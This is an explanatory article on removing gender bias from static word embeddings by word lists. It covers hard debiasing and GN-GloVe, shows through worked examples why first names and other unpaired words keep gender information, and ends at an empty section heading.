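# Why debiasing by word lists leaves gender information in names and other unpaired words

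## How word lists are used to remove gender from word vectors

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. During the 2010s, embeddings became common in language software, from web search to CV parsing. In 2016, researchers showed that a popular embedding trained on news articles reproduced gender stereotypes, and they proposed removing the stereotypes using short word lists written in advance. A second list-based method followed in 2018. Since 2019, researchers have disputed how much gender information such lists can remove.

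### Words as vectors

Linguists of the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate the point with counts from Wikipedia. The word "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times, near "data" 8 times and near "computer" twice. For "digital" the same three counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and for "information" they are 5, 3,982 and 3,325. Each set of three counts is already a small vector. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

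$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u \cdot v$, the dot product, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The cosine of "information" with "digital" is 0.996, and with "cherry" it is 0.018. The 2016 debiasing method described below rescales its vectors to length 1 so that the cosine equals the dot product.

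Practical embeddings represent each word with between 50 and 1,000 numbers instead of raw counts, and no single number has a clear meaning. One widely used program, word2vec, starts with random vectors and works through the text, moving each word's vector towards those of nearby words and away from those of randomly chosen words. Another, GloVe (short for Global Vectors), fits the vectors to co-occurrence counts for the whole text. Both produce static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Later language models compute a new vector for a word in each new context.

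Differences between vectors also carry meaning. If you take the vector for "king", subtract the vector for "man" and add the vector for "woman", the result is close to the vector for "queen".

### How gender gets into the vectors

The same arithmetic can also reproduce gender stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, which represents each of 3 million English words and phrases as 300 numbers. The arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

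The vector for "nurse" is closer to words for women than to words for men, although nobody had labelled any word as male or female. Simple counts of adjacent words do not explain this. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers remark on what they find unusual, so those counts would make nursing look like a man's job. But two words can end up with similar vectors either because they often appear side by side (first-order similarity) or because they appear near the same other words, even if they never appear together (second-order similarity). "Nurse" shares many neighbours with words for women, so training places their vectors close together.

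The vectors also partly reflect the world outside the text. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57, across 62 occupations, between a job's gender association in an embedding and the actual split of men and women in that job in the United Kingdom. But training can exaggerate the associations in the text. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) reports that "nurse" would have a gender association of −0.190, where negative values mean female, if the embedding reproduced the statistics of its training text exactly. In the trained embedding, the value is −1.047. For "king", which is male by definition, the corresponding values are 0.058 and 0.200.

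Bolukbasi and colleagues worried about how gender associations in a word embedding affect software that uses it. In their example, someone searches for a computer science doctoral student at a university whose student pages are identical except for the names. Because the embedding places computing terms nearer to "John" than to "Mary", a search engine that used it could rank John's page above Mary's.

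Gender bias in word vectors can be direct or indirect. Direct bias means that a neutral word is closer to one member of a gender pair than to the other. "Nurse", for example, is closer to "woman" than to "man", though it is fairly close to both because nurses are people. Indirect bias is an association between two gender-neutral words that arises from gender. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. Indirect bias is harder to identify because words that share a gender lean can also be related for other reasons. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be close anyway.

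### Hard debiasing, step by step

Hard debiasing, a 2016 method that some later papers call WED, edits a finished embedding without changing the training text or procedure. It has three steps.

The method begins by finding the gender direction, which is the direction in the vector space that best separates listed male words from their female partners. One pair is not enough because its words can differ in more than gender. "Man", for example, can also be an exclamation, a verb or a word for people in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten definitional pairs: three of pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two of family words (mother–father and daughter–son), one of first names (Mary–John) and four of other words for the sexes (woman–man, girl–boy, female–male and gal–guy). To check the pairs, they asked crowdworkers for words that are male or female by definition,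 then tested whether each word lay nearer to the correct member of a pair. The she–he pair sorted 92% of the words correctly. Mary–John, the only pair of names, had the lowest accuracy, at 75%.

If $\mu_i$ is the average of the two vectors in pair $D_i$, the method computes

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{w \in D_i} (w-\mu_i)(w-\mu_i)^{\top}$$

and takes the gender direction $g$ to be the unit vector along which $C$ shows the most variation (its leading eigenvector, or first principal component). If the ten differences were parallel, this one direction would account for all of the variation. In the 2016 embedding it accounted for about 60%, by the reckoning of Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*. When they repeated the procedure on embeddings of their own, one direction covered little more than 40%. So "the" gender direction is an approximation,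 and its quality varies with the embedding.

With $g$ in hand, direct bias becomes a number. For a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral,

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w,g)|^c$$

where $c$ sets the strictness. At $c = 0$ any overlap with $g$ at all counts in full; at $c = 1$ the formula is a plain average. For 327 occupation words in the news embedding, that average was 0.08.

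The next step, neutralising, removes a word vector's component along the gender direction and then scales the rest back to length 1.

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w \cdot g)\,g\|}$$

Last, the method equalises certain pairs of gendered words, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It makes the two words identical except for opposite components along the gender direction. With $\mu$ for the average of the pair and $\nu = \mu - (\mu \cdot g)\,g$ for the part of that average lying outside the gender direction, the new vectors are

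$$e_{1,2} = \nu \pm \sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\; g$$

where the word that had the larger component along $g$ takes the plus sign.

Neutralising is not sufficient on its own, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, the gender direction and one other, with "grandmother" at (0.8, 0.6), "grandfather" at (0, 1) and "babysit" at (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of "babysit" with "grandmother" is 0.96 and with "grandfather" 0.80, so "babysit" clearly leans female. Neutralising moves "babysit" to (0, 1), which changes the dot products to 0.6 and 1.0. The word now leans male, because "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differ in the other dimension. Equalising moves "grandmother" to (0.6, 0.8) and "grandfather" to (−0.6, 0.8), which gives "babysit" a dot product of exactly 0.8 with each.

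The plus and minus signs come from centring the two words before rescaling them. Centring is needed because "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of the gender direction in real embeddings, with "female" further out. Without it, rescaling would give both words the same vector.

Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that equalising can remove useful distinctions. For example, English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and equalising removes this difference from the word vectors. They also offered a milder variant, soft debiasing, which balances removing gender against keeping the original similarities between words, but it removed less of the stereotyping.

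### The lists and their sizes

Everything in this procedure depends on which words go where, and the method settles that with lists.

| List | Size | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional pairs | 10 pairs | Fix the gender direction |
| Gender-specific seed words | 218 words | Serve as examples for a classifier |
| Extended gender-specific words | 6,449 words | Escape neutralising |
| Equalise pairs | 52 pairs | Become symmetrical about the gender direction |

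Bolukbasi and colleagues listed gendered words and treated every other word as neutral, because gendered words are far fewer. They started from 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases and used WordNet, a lexical database, to pick out those whose definitions contain a word such as "female", "man", "sister" or "husband". They then checked the candidates by hand. For example, they removed "mating", which is not gendered although its definition contains both "male" and "female". When in doubt, they treated a word as neutral, as they did with all words for clothing. The remaining 218 words include "king", "actress", "beard", "uterus" and, because of how WordNet defines animals, "deer" and "lion". The choice was partly subjective, as they acknowledged, and ought to vary with the application.

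The full embedding has 3 million entries, too many to inspect. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on the 26,377 words, with the 218 as positive examples, and ran it over the rest to produce the list of 6,449. In cross-validation, where the classifier labels words held back from its training, its F-score was 0.627. The F-score combines the share of the classifier's picks that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The paper also reports an accuracy of well over 99%, but this means little because so few of the words are positive that a program calling every word neutral would be right 99.2% of the time. When the two classes are weighted equally, the classifier's accuracy is 95%.

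The data that Bolukbasi and colleagues released with their code contains a shorter extended list of 1,441 words. The released lists are reproduced in *Bias Mitigation (Debias)*, part of the documentation for WEFE, a software package for measuring and reducing bias in embeddings. They show that the classifier wrongly labelled "chocolate eclair" and "overnight delivery" as gender-specific. These errors do little harm because they only exempt a few neutral phrases from neutralising. Leaving a gendered word off the list matters more, because the word is then neutralised as if it were "table" or "seven".

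The equalise pairs came partly from crowdworkers. Most are obvious counterparts (king–queen, nephew–niece, businessman–businesswoman), but a few are looser (monastery–convent, prostate cancer–ovarian cancer, fella–granny).

### What the method guarantees

Hard debiasing provably makes every neutralised word equally close to both members of any equalised pair. The members $e_1$ and $e_2$ of an equalised pair differ only along the gender direction $g$, so $e_1 - e_2$ is parallel to $g$. A neutralised word $w$ has no component along $g$, so $w \cdot (e_1 - e_2) = 0$ and therefore $w \cdot e_1 = w \cdot e_2$. For vectors of length 1, equal dot products imply equal distances.

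After debiasing, a neutralised word is exactly as close to one word of an equalised pair as to the other, which removes direct bias against the listed pairs. This guarantee applies only between a neutralised word and an equalised pair. Most words can be neutralised, since even an extended list of 6,449 gender-specific words leaves about 99.8% of the vocabulary as neutral. But there are only 52 equalised pairs, or 104 words at most. "Wives" and "husbands" are one of these pairs, but "wife" and "husband" are not. Both singular words are on the gender-specific list and keep their gender, so a neutralised word may still lie nearer to one than to the other. It may also lie near "beard", which keeps its gender and has no partner to balance it. Almost all first names are missing from the lists. The proof also does not constrain the distance between two neutralised words, which is where indirect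 bias is found.

### The results of 2016

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the method by using the embedding to generate analogies to she–he. They scored pairs of words $x$ and $y$ by the cosine between (she − he) and ($x - y$), ignoring pairs too far apart to be related, and had ten crowdworkers judge each of the top 150. Before debiasing, a majority of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. Hard debiasing reduced this share to 6%. The number of analogies that workers considered appropriate, such as queen–king, stayed about the same.

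The drop is real, but the test could hardly have had another result. "She" and "he" are an equalised pair, so after debiasing their difference lies exactly along $g$. The difference between two neutralised words is at right angles to $g$, so any analogy made of two such words scores zero, and nurse–surgeon cannot reappear whatever else remains in the vectors. Nine stereotyped analogies did survive, including hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and maid–housekeeper. Each contains a word from the list of 218, which fits this account. The experiment shows that the method has the effect expected from the algebra and that people notice the difference, but it was not designed to detect gender information in directions other than $g$.

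The evidence that debiasing leaves the embedding usable is more independent. Scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1 on two standard sets of human word-similarity judgements, and stayed at 57.0 on a standard analogy test. Results for the full 3 million entries changed just as little.

For indirect bias the 2016 paper has a measure but no comparable test. Write $w_\perp$ for a word vector with its gender component taken out. The share of the similarity between two words that is due to gender is then

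$$\beta(w,v) = \left( w \cdot v - \frac{w_\perp \cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|} \right) \Big/ \; w \cdot v$$

By this formula, gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist", 35% of that between "softball" and "waitress", and almost none of that between "softball" and "pitcher". After debiasing, the five occupations nearest the softball end of a line from "softball" to "football" were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. "Receptionist" and "waitress" had dropped out of the top five, but "bookkeeper" had fallen only from second to fourth.

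Bolukbasi and colleagues called this a promising qualitative improvement but conceded that they could not properly quantify it, because no ground truth exists for how much of a similarity is due to gender. They also wrote that indirect associations, like the one between "receptionist" and "softball", would remain even if one deleted both words of every gender pair from an embedding, along with unpaired words such as "beard" and "uterus". The formula for $\beta$ has a related weakness, since it counts as gender only what lies along $g$. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) objected that the 2016 work treated indirect bias mostly as a nuance and gave no method for handling it.

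### Gender-neutral GloVe

The second list-based method acts during training. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) criticized hard debiasing because it depends on a classifier, whose mistakes carry through to the final vectors, and because it removes gender information that fields such as medicine may need. They proposed gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe), which reserves one entry of each vector for gender and is designed to keep gender out of the others. Anyone who wants neutral vectors can then drop the reserved entry.

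Lists still do the steering. Zhao and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words by their WordNet definitions, and added two terms to the quantity that GloVe minimises in training:

$$J = J_G + \lambda_d J_D + \lambda_e J_E$$

$J_G$ is the ordinary GloVe objective, which fits the vectors to the co-occurrence counts. $J_D$ pushes the reserved entries of the listed male words and the listed female words towards opposite extremes. $J_E$ penalises any component along a gender direction in the remaining entries of neutral words. The program re-estimates that direction from a predefined set of word pairs at the start of each pass through the data. The weights $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_e$ were both 0.8.

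The new method, GN-GloVe, did less well than hard debiasing on the measure that hard debiasing targets, the size of an occupation word's projection on the she–he direction. The average was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe after hard debiasing. Zhao and colleagues argued that GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitional gender from stereotype. They tested this with 440 questions, each requiring the best match to he–she from four pairs: one gendered by definition (waiter–waitress), one stereotyped (doctor–nurse) and two unrelated. GN-GloVe chose the definitional pair 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for hard debiasing and 80.2% for ordinary GloVe.

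The results of that comparison depend a good deal on the word lists. Of the 22 definitional pairs in the test, 20 contain words that GN-GloVe had used as seeds in training. GN-GloVe correctly answered all 400 questions built from those 20 pairs, but only 75% of the 40 questions built from the other two. Hard debiasing scored 25% on those 40 questions, no better than a random choice among four options. Forty questions from two pairs are weak evidence, but they suggest that both methods handle unlisted gendered words much worse than listed ones.

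Zhao and colleagues also tried the vectors in a program for coreference resolution, the task of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe, the program scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that matched occupational stereotypes than on sentences that reversed them. Hard debiasing cut the gap to 15.7 points, and GN-GloVe cut it to 20.5, or to 16.1 with the reserved entry left out. Each method removed up to about half of the gap, with almost no loss in performance on a general coreference benchmark.

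They expected their approach to work in any language for which someone could supply seed words. A 2019 survey, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, expressed less confidence that either method would work in languages with grammatical gender, where most nouns are marked for gender even when they don't refer to people.

Both methods date from the period of static embeddings, and success in both means that a word's vector has a small projection on a gender direction defined by the listed words. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of the gender information could still be recovered from the vectors either method produced, and Jurafsky and Martin still describe removing such bias as an open problem.

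## Which gendered words the lists miss

Bolukbasi and colleagues built their lists mainly from dictionary definitions, but words can carry gender in other ways. Thousands of first names carry gender, for example, but the lists contain almost none of them.

### Four kinds of gendered word

Paired gender words, such as "queen" and "king", are gendered by meaning, and each differs from its partner in little else. Words such as "uterus" and "breastfeed" are gendered by definition or biology but have no partner. First names are gendered by statistics. Nearly all Susans are women, though nothing in the meaning of the name requires it. Words such as "receptionist" are gendered only by stereotype. The meaning of "receptionist" includes men, but many people picture a woman, and the text that embeddings learn from reflects this.

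"Uterus" and "Susan" are unpaired gendered words, which carry gender but have no clear opposite-sex counterpart. Hard debiasing treats each word according to which list it is on.

| Kind of word | Examples | What hard debiasing does |
|---|---|---|
| Paired gender words | queen, king | Keeps their gender if they are listed, and equalises 52 pairs |
| Unpaired, gendered by definition or biology | uterus, womb | Keeps their gender if they are listed |
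| First names | John, Mary | Neutralises them, apart from a few stray entries |
| Gendered only by stereotype | receptionist, nurse | Neutralises them |

### Words that are hard to place

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) describe "beard", "estrogen" and "rabbi" as words that usually go with one sex but have exceptions. Some women have beards, men have small amounts of estrogen, and Reform Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis. They meant to treat a word as neutral when in doubt, yet their 218 gender-specific seed words include "beard" and "estrogen" but not "rabbi". Their equalise list also pairs "estrogen" with "testosterone". The three words could just as reasonably be sorted differently, since "rabbi" is in effect a male word wherever only men can be ordained, and elsewhere it is at most stereotyped.

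"Beard" is on the seed list but "mustache" is not, so hard debiasing removes the gender component from "mustache" and leaves "beard" associated with men. After debiasing, the embedding's top she–he analogies included mustache–beard, with "mustache" as the feminine counterpart of "beard". None of the ten crowdworkers who judged this analogy found it appropriate. The analogy uterus–intestine arose in the same way.

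Clothing words are also hard to classify. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated clothing as neutral throughout, but their instructions to crowdworkers gave "menswear" as an example of a word that is male by definition. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024) treat "bikini", like "beard", as an unpaired gendered word. The longer gender-specific list that WEFE reproduces includes "negligee". It also includes "socialite", which exempts that word from debiasing even though the 2016 paper used it to illustrate stereotyping, as one of the five occupations closest to "she".

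Occupations with a feminine ending pose a different problem, because the masculine form is often used for everyone. In 2018 Kaiji Lu and colleagues drew up 124 pairs for swapping gendered words in training text, including manager–manageress. Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected that "manager" has become neutral over time, so swapping it for "manageress" perpetuates the older, male reading. The 2016 seed list, by contrast, contains "actress", "waitress" and "hostess" but not "actor", "waiter" or "host", so hard debiasing neutralises "waiter" and leaves "waitress" female. That suits speakers who use "actor" for either sex, but it makes "actress" an unpaired gendered word.

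Even pronouns do not form one-to-one pairs. "His" corresponds to "her" in "his book" and to "hers" in "the book is his", while "her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her". A program that swaps words in running text can use the grammar to choose the right form, but an embedding has only one vector per spelling. The 2016 lists pair "his" with "her", which leaves "him" and "hers" on the gender-specific list without partners. "Mum" is also on that list without a partner, because the equalise list pairs "dad" with the American spelling "mom".

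Each spelling also has only one vector, which all of the word's senses share. The profession of nursing is gender-neutral, as Bolukbasi and colleagues noted, but nursing a baby is not. The longer list exempts "PA" and "MA", presumably because "pa" and "ma" are words for parents, but in American news the capitals more often stand for Pennsylvania and Massachusetts.

### Why John has no opposite

"He" and "she" have the same grammatical role and differ in little besides gender. First names differ in how common they are, in the age and ethnicity of the people who have them, and in gender-specificity, which is how unevenly a name is split between men and women in a population. One simple measure of gender-specificity is the share of people with the name who belong to its majority sex, from 50% to 100%. John is close to 100%, while Taylor is much closer to 50%.

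The figure also depends on the population. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy, so an embedding trained on international news represents both uses with one vector. Some names, such as Rose, Mark and Amber, are also ordinary words. The news embedding has separate vectors for "Mark" and "mark", but "Mark" can also be the ordinary word at the start of a sentence. Hall Maudslay and colleagues lowercased their training text, so the name and the verb share one vector.

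The US Social Security Administration's counts of first names by sex, taken from applications for Social Security cards, give a sense of scale. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) started with the names given to at least 1,000 people born between 1938 and 2017, which cover more than 99% of the people in the data. They kept the names that appeared in the news embedding, then discarded the fifth that looked least like names, to catch cases such as "May" and "Virginia", whose vectors mostly reflect the month and the state. That left 6,340 names.

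None of the 52 equalised pairs contains a first name. The full list is in *Source code for fee.debias.hard_debias*, part of Fair Embedding Engine, another software package for reducing bias in embeddings. Five pairs, such as He–She, repeat others with capital letters, so only 47 are distinct. Pairing all 6,340 names would take 3,170 pairs.

It would also be hard to decide which names to pair. Swinger and colleagues used a program to sort the names into twelve groups by their vectors alone, then looked up who has those names. The groups differed in age and ethnicity as well as gender. Two groups were each 98% female. One included Janice, Jeanette and Mattie and had an average birth year of 1968, while the other included Amanda, Renee and Zoe and had an average of 1983. Among words for occupations and roles, the older group was most strongly associated with "registered nurse", "homemaker" and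 "chairwoman", and the younger group with "hostess", "cheerleader" and "dietitian".

Two other groups were almost entirely male. The one with Keith, Alfred and Stan was 86% white, and the one with Marlon, Demetrius and Dashaun was 32% Black. The occupational words for Keith's group were "pitchman", "retired" and "pundit", and for Marlon's they were "cab driver", "jailer" and "schoolboy". Someone looking for the opposite of Janice could reasonably choose a name from either group, but the difference between that name's vector and Janice's would then contain age or ethnicity as well as gender. The difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" contains much less information about age or ethnicity.

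Names are also hard to pair because they differ in frequency and in how strongly they indicate gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of matching John with Taylor, which fails because many Taylors are already men. James and Sybil are both clearly gendered, but James is so much more common that replacing it with Sybil would distort a text. There are also fewer men's names than women's, since parents choose from a wider range of names for girls, and each man's name has more bearers on average. Based on the figures for the twelve groups, the average name in Swinger and colleagues' sample belongs to a woman about two-thirds of the time.

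These names are the largest gap in the lists, and they may also be the most important one. Yarrabelly and colleagues merged each pair of listed gendered words into a single word throughout a text, so that an embedding trained on it had the same vector for "he" and "she". From this and other experiments, they concluded that stereotypical names are the main source of gender bias in static embeddings, ahead of the gendered words themselves.

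### How the 2016 lists treat names

The 2016 paper uses John and Mary in its search-engine example and as a definitional pair. The pair correctly sorted only 75% of the words gendered by definition, but 87% of stereotyped words such as "sewing" and "football", nearly as many as she–he. No other pair did so much better on stereotypes than on definitions. The difference between the two names seems to reflect what people associate with men and women more than what the words for them mean.

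Bolukbasi and colleagues built their working vocabulary by removing every entry that contained a capital letter, a digit or punctuation. Applied strictly, this rule also removes John and Mary, so they must have put those two names back or taken their vectors from the full embedding. The 218 seed words include no first names, and according to the paper, the classifier that extended the list was trained only on the lower-case vocabulary. Its training data therefore contained almost no first names in either class, although it was then used to label thousands of them.

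The choice of names on the longer list that Bolukbasi and colleagues released looks close to arbitrary. "John" and "Mary" are missing, so hard debiasing neutralises them just as it neutralises "table". "Effie", "Evelynn", "Djamila", "Tahirah" and "Theodoric" are on the list and keep their gender. So do "jane" and "mae" in lower case, the plurals "Jims" and "Kens", and the full name of the film star Joan Crawford, which is a single entry.

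The treatment of names also conflicts with the instructions given to crowdworkers. "Jane" was an example in the request for words that are female by definition, and the guide to judging analogies listed John–man and Mary–woman as an appropriate match. Before debiasing, Mary–John was among the top 150 she–he analogies, and nine of the ten workers considered it appropriate. It is absent from the list produced after debiasing, as any pair of neutralised words would be, so the method removed a gender association that was correct by its own test.

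Later implementations of hard debiasing do not always treat names as the original does. Responsibly, an open-source package that reimplements the 2016 method, exempts the definitional pairs from neutralising and equalises them along with the other pairs, so Mary and John become symmetrical. According to a comment in its code, the longer list came from only part of the embedding, so the package exempts the lower-case, upper-case and capitalised forms of every listed word. The stray "jane" in that list therefore exempts "Jane" as well.

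### Three ways to treat a name

Someone making a list can neutralise a name, leave it alone or find it a partner. None of these is satisfactory.

Neutralising a name is meant to remove its gender as a stereotype, though gender can survive in the rest of the vector. It also discards information that a language program may need, for instance to work out that "she" refers to Mary, not John. Yarrabelly and colleagues may have seen the effect of this loss in BERT, a language model that computes a new vector for a word in each context. When they trained it to treat every noun outside a list of gendered words as neutral, its score on a test of grammatical judgement fell from 57.6 to 54.1. They suspected that names were partly responsible, because the test has sentences such as "Harry coughed himself into a fit", where "himself" is acceptable only if Harry is male. This is still a hypothesis, because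 the test also covers verb forms and tenses, which the training could have disturbed.

Leaving a name unchanged preserves its gender information and is the natural choice for anyone who thinks that John is male in much the same sense as "uncle" is. But it does not stop a search engine from ranking John's page above Mary's, the example with which the 2016 paper begins. Neutralising both names does not reliably solve that problem either, because hard debiasing guarantees equal distances only for equalised pairs, so the method as released offers no guarantee for this example.

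If John and Mary are an equalised pair, "computer programmer" ends up exactly as close to one name as to the other, but equalising also averages away the names' other differences. This loses little for "he" and "she". For Keith and Janice it would blend associations with two generations, and for Marlon and Janice it would blend ethnic associations as well. Equalising also guarantees equal closeness only within a pair, so a neutral word could be equally close to John and Mary and still be closer to Keith than to Amanda. Names that are only slightly gendered, like Taylor, have no sensible partner. Hall Maudslay and colleagues matched 2,500 men's names with 2,500 women's names by frequency and gender-specificity, which addresses some of these problems but doesn't account for age or ethnicity.

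### What a two-gender list leaves out

All three options assume that a name or a noun belongs somewhere between male and female. The gender direction runs between those two ends, each pair has one male and one female member, and the Social Security data records only two sexes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledged that strict pairing imposes a gender binary and that research on reducing bias had almost entirely ignored non-binary people. Swinger and colleagues could not say how well a method based on names would detect bias against non-binary people, although it did find offensive associations with transgender people.

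The longer 2016 list contains two words that don't fit into male-female pairs. "Fa'afafine" is a Samoan term and "bakla" a Filipino one, both for people assigned male at birth who live in ways their societies regard as feminine or as a separate gender. The classifier marked both words as gender-specific, so hard debiasing leaves their vectors unchanged. The equalise list has no partner for either, and it is hard to see what one would be. A position on a line from "he" to "she" cannot distinguish a word for a third gender from a word unrelated to gender, since both may fall near the middle.

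## Why gender survives when one direction is removed

Neutralising removes one direction from a space that has 300 dimensions in the 2016 news embedding. For names and stereotyped words, the other 299 also carry a good deal of gender information, so neutralising doesn't remove it completely.

### The argument

Any word vector $w$ splits into a part along the gender direction $g$ and a remainder $w_\perp$ at right angles to it. The dot product of two words splits in the same way:

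$$w \cdot v = (w \cdot g)(v \cdot g) + w_\perp \cdot v_\perp$$

The argument that gender survives has four premises.

1. The similarity of two words is the sum of a gender part, $(w \cdot g)(v \cdot g)$, and the dot product of their remainders.
2. Neutralising sets the gender part to zero and leaves the remainders alone, apart from rescaling them.
3. Names and stereotyped words share contexts, so their remainders still vary with gender.
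4. Equalising makes the remainders of two words identical, but only if a list pairs those words.

If all four conditions hold, a neutralised "engineer" can stay closer to "John" than to "Mary" as long as the word list does not pair the two names.

### A worked example

Suppose an embedding has only three dimensions: gender, context (positive for words that appear in technical writing) and everything else. The numbers are invented. John is at (1, 1, 2), Mary at (−1, −1, 2) and "engineer" at (1, 2, 0). The two names have length $\sqrt{1+1+4} = \sqrt6$ and "engineer" has length $\sqrt{1+4} = \sqrt5$, so the cosines are

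$$\cos(\text{John}, \text{engineer}) = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 0}{\sqrt6\,\sqrt5} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.55$$

$$\cos(\text{Mary}, \text{engineer}) = \frac{-1 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 0}{\sqrt6\,\sqrt5} = \frac{-3}{\sqrt{30}} \approx -0.55$$

The gap between them is 1.10. Of the 3 in John's numerator, gender contributes 1 and context contributes 2.

The released version of hard debiasing neutralises all three words by setting their gender entries to zero. John becomes (0, 1, 2), Mary (0, −1, 2) and "engineer" (0, 2, 0), with lengths $\sqrt5$, $\sqrt5$ and 2. The cosines of John and Mary with "engineer" are then $\pm 2/(2\sqrt5) \approx \pm 0.45$, a gap of 0.89.

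If the method neutralises only "engineer", the names keep their length of $\sqrt6$. The cosines are then $\pm 2/(2\sqrt6) \approx \pm 0.41$, and the gap is 0.82. Neutralising the names as well makes the gap slightly larger in this example, because removing the gender entry shortens a name's vector and context then makes up more of it.

Equalising the names starts by scaling them to length 1, which gives (0.41, 0.41, 0.82) and (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). Their average, (0, 0, 0.82), has no gender component, so it is also $\nu$, and $\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2} = \sqrt{1 - 2/3} \approx 0.58$. The new vectors are (0.58, 0, 0.82) for John and (−0.58, 0, 0.82) for Mary. A neutralised "engineer", scaled to (0, 1, 0), has a dot product of 0 with both.

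| Treatment | Cosine with John | Cosine with Mary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | −0.55 | 1.10 |
| All three words neutralised | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| Only "engineer" neutralised | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.82 |
| "Engineer" neutralised, names equalised | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unlisted pair with the same starting vectors, say Paul and Amy, would keep a gap of 0.82 or 0.89.

Gender accounts for 18% of the original similarity between John and "engineer" by the 2016 measure of indirect bias, $\beta$ = (0.548 − 0.447)/0.548. But if John appears in technical writing only because most of the engineers in the text are men, all of the similarity comes from gender.

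### How much lies along the gender direction

Any word vector can be split into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. Neutralising removes the part along the gender direction $g$, so its effect depends on the size of that part, which is usually tiny in real embeddings. In the news embedding, the average occupation word has a component of about 0.08 along $g$. For two such words, the gender direction contributes 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to their similarity. For comparison, *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) found an average cosine of 0.13 between words drawn at random from the same embedding.

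Neutralising therefore barely changes how similar most neutral words are to one another, which Gonen and Goldberg observed is true almost by definition. The exceptions are pairs in which both words have a large gender component and pairs that have little else in common.

### Whether the remainders carry gender

Whether the remainders carry gender depends on the text, so a small gender part doesn't prove that they do. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite research on Wikipedia which found "husband" significantly more often in articles about women and "baseball" more often in articles about men. A woman's name therefore picks up "husband" as a neighbour, although "husband" is a male word. Such shared neighbours can pull women's names together in any direction, not only along the line between "he" and "she".

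The best direct evidence comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020). In *Null It Out*, they trained a series of classifiers to predict whether a word leaned male or female, removing the direction each classifier used before training the next. They report that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions at right angles to one another, many of them harder to interpret than he–she. They labeled each word by its original position on the he–she line, so the finding concerns gender lean in the embedding, which is not quite the same as the sex of the people who have a given name.

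Another possible explanation is that gender follows a curve, which no straight direction could capture. Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded in 2019 that gender bias is not linear. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020), Vargas and Cotterell tested this idea by rebuilding hard debiasing with kernels, functions that let a method for straight lines work on curved shapes. They tried five non-linear kernels and mixtures of them. None did noticeably better than the ordinary method, including on indirect bias, so Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the bias.

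That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The kernel versions learn from the same kind of short list of pairs, so they could fail for the same reason as the original. The result does suggest that making the method nonlinear won't make up for a short list. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) cites this result and builds on a different method because the effectiveness of hard debiasing is in doubt.

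### Equalising thousands of names

If equalising works only for listed pairs, a longer list should help the listed names and do little for other words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues came close to testing this when they added their 2,500 pairs of first names to the equalise list. One measure compared how strongly men's and women's names were associated with career words rather than family words. The longer list cut the effect size from 1.15 to 0.59 in an embedding trained on news and from 1.67 to 0.85 in one trained on Wikipedia.

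They also checked whether the most gendered words still formed male and female clusters. Using the longer list reduced cluster purity by 11% on news and 1% on Wikipedia, compared with the untreated embeddings. Equalising moved the names but did not separate "nurse" from "receptionist".

### When projection is enough

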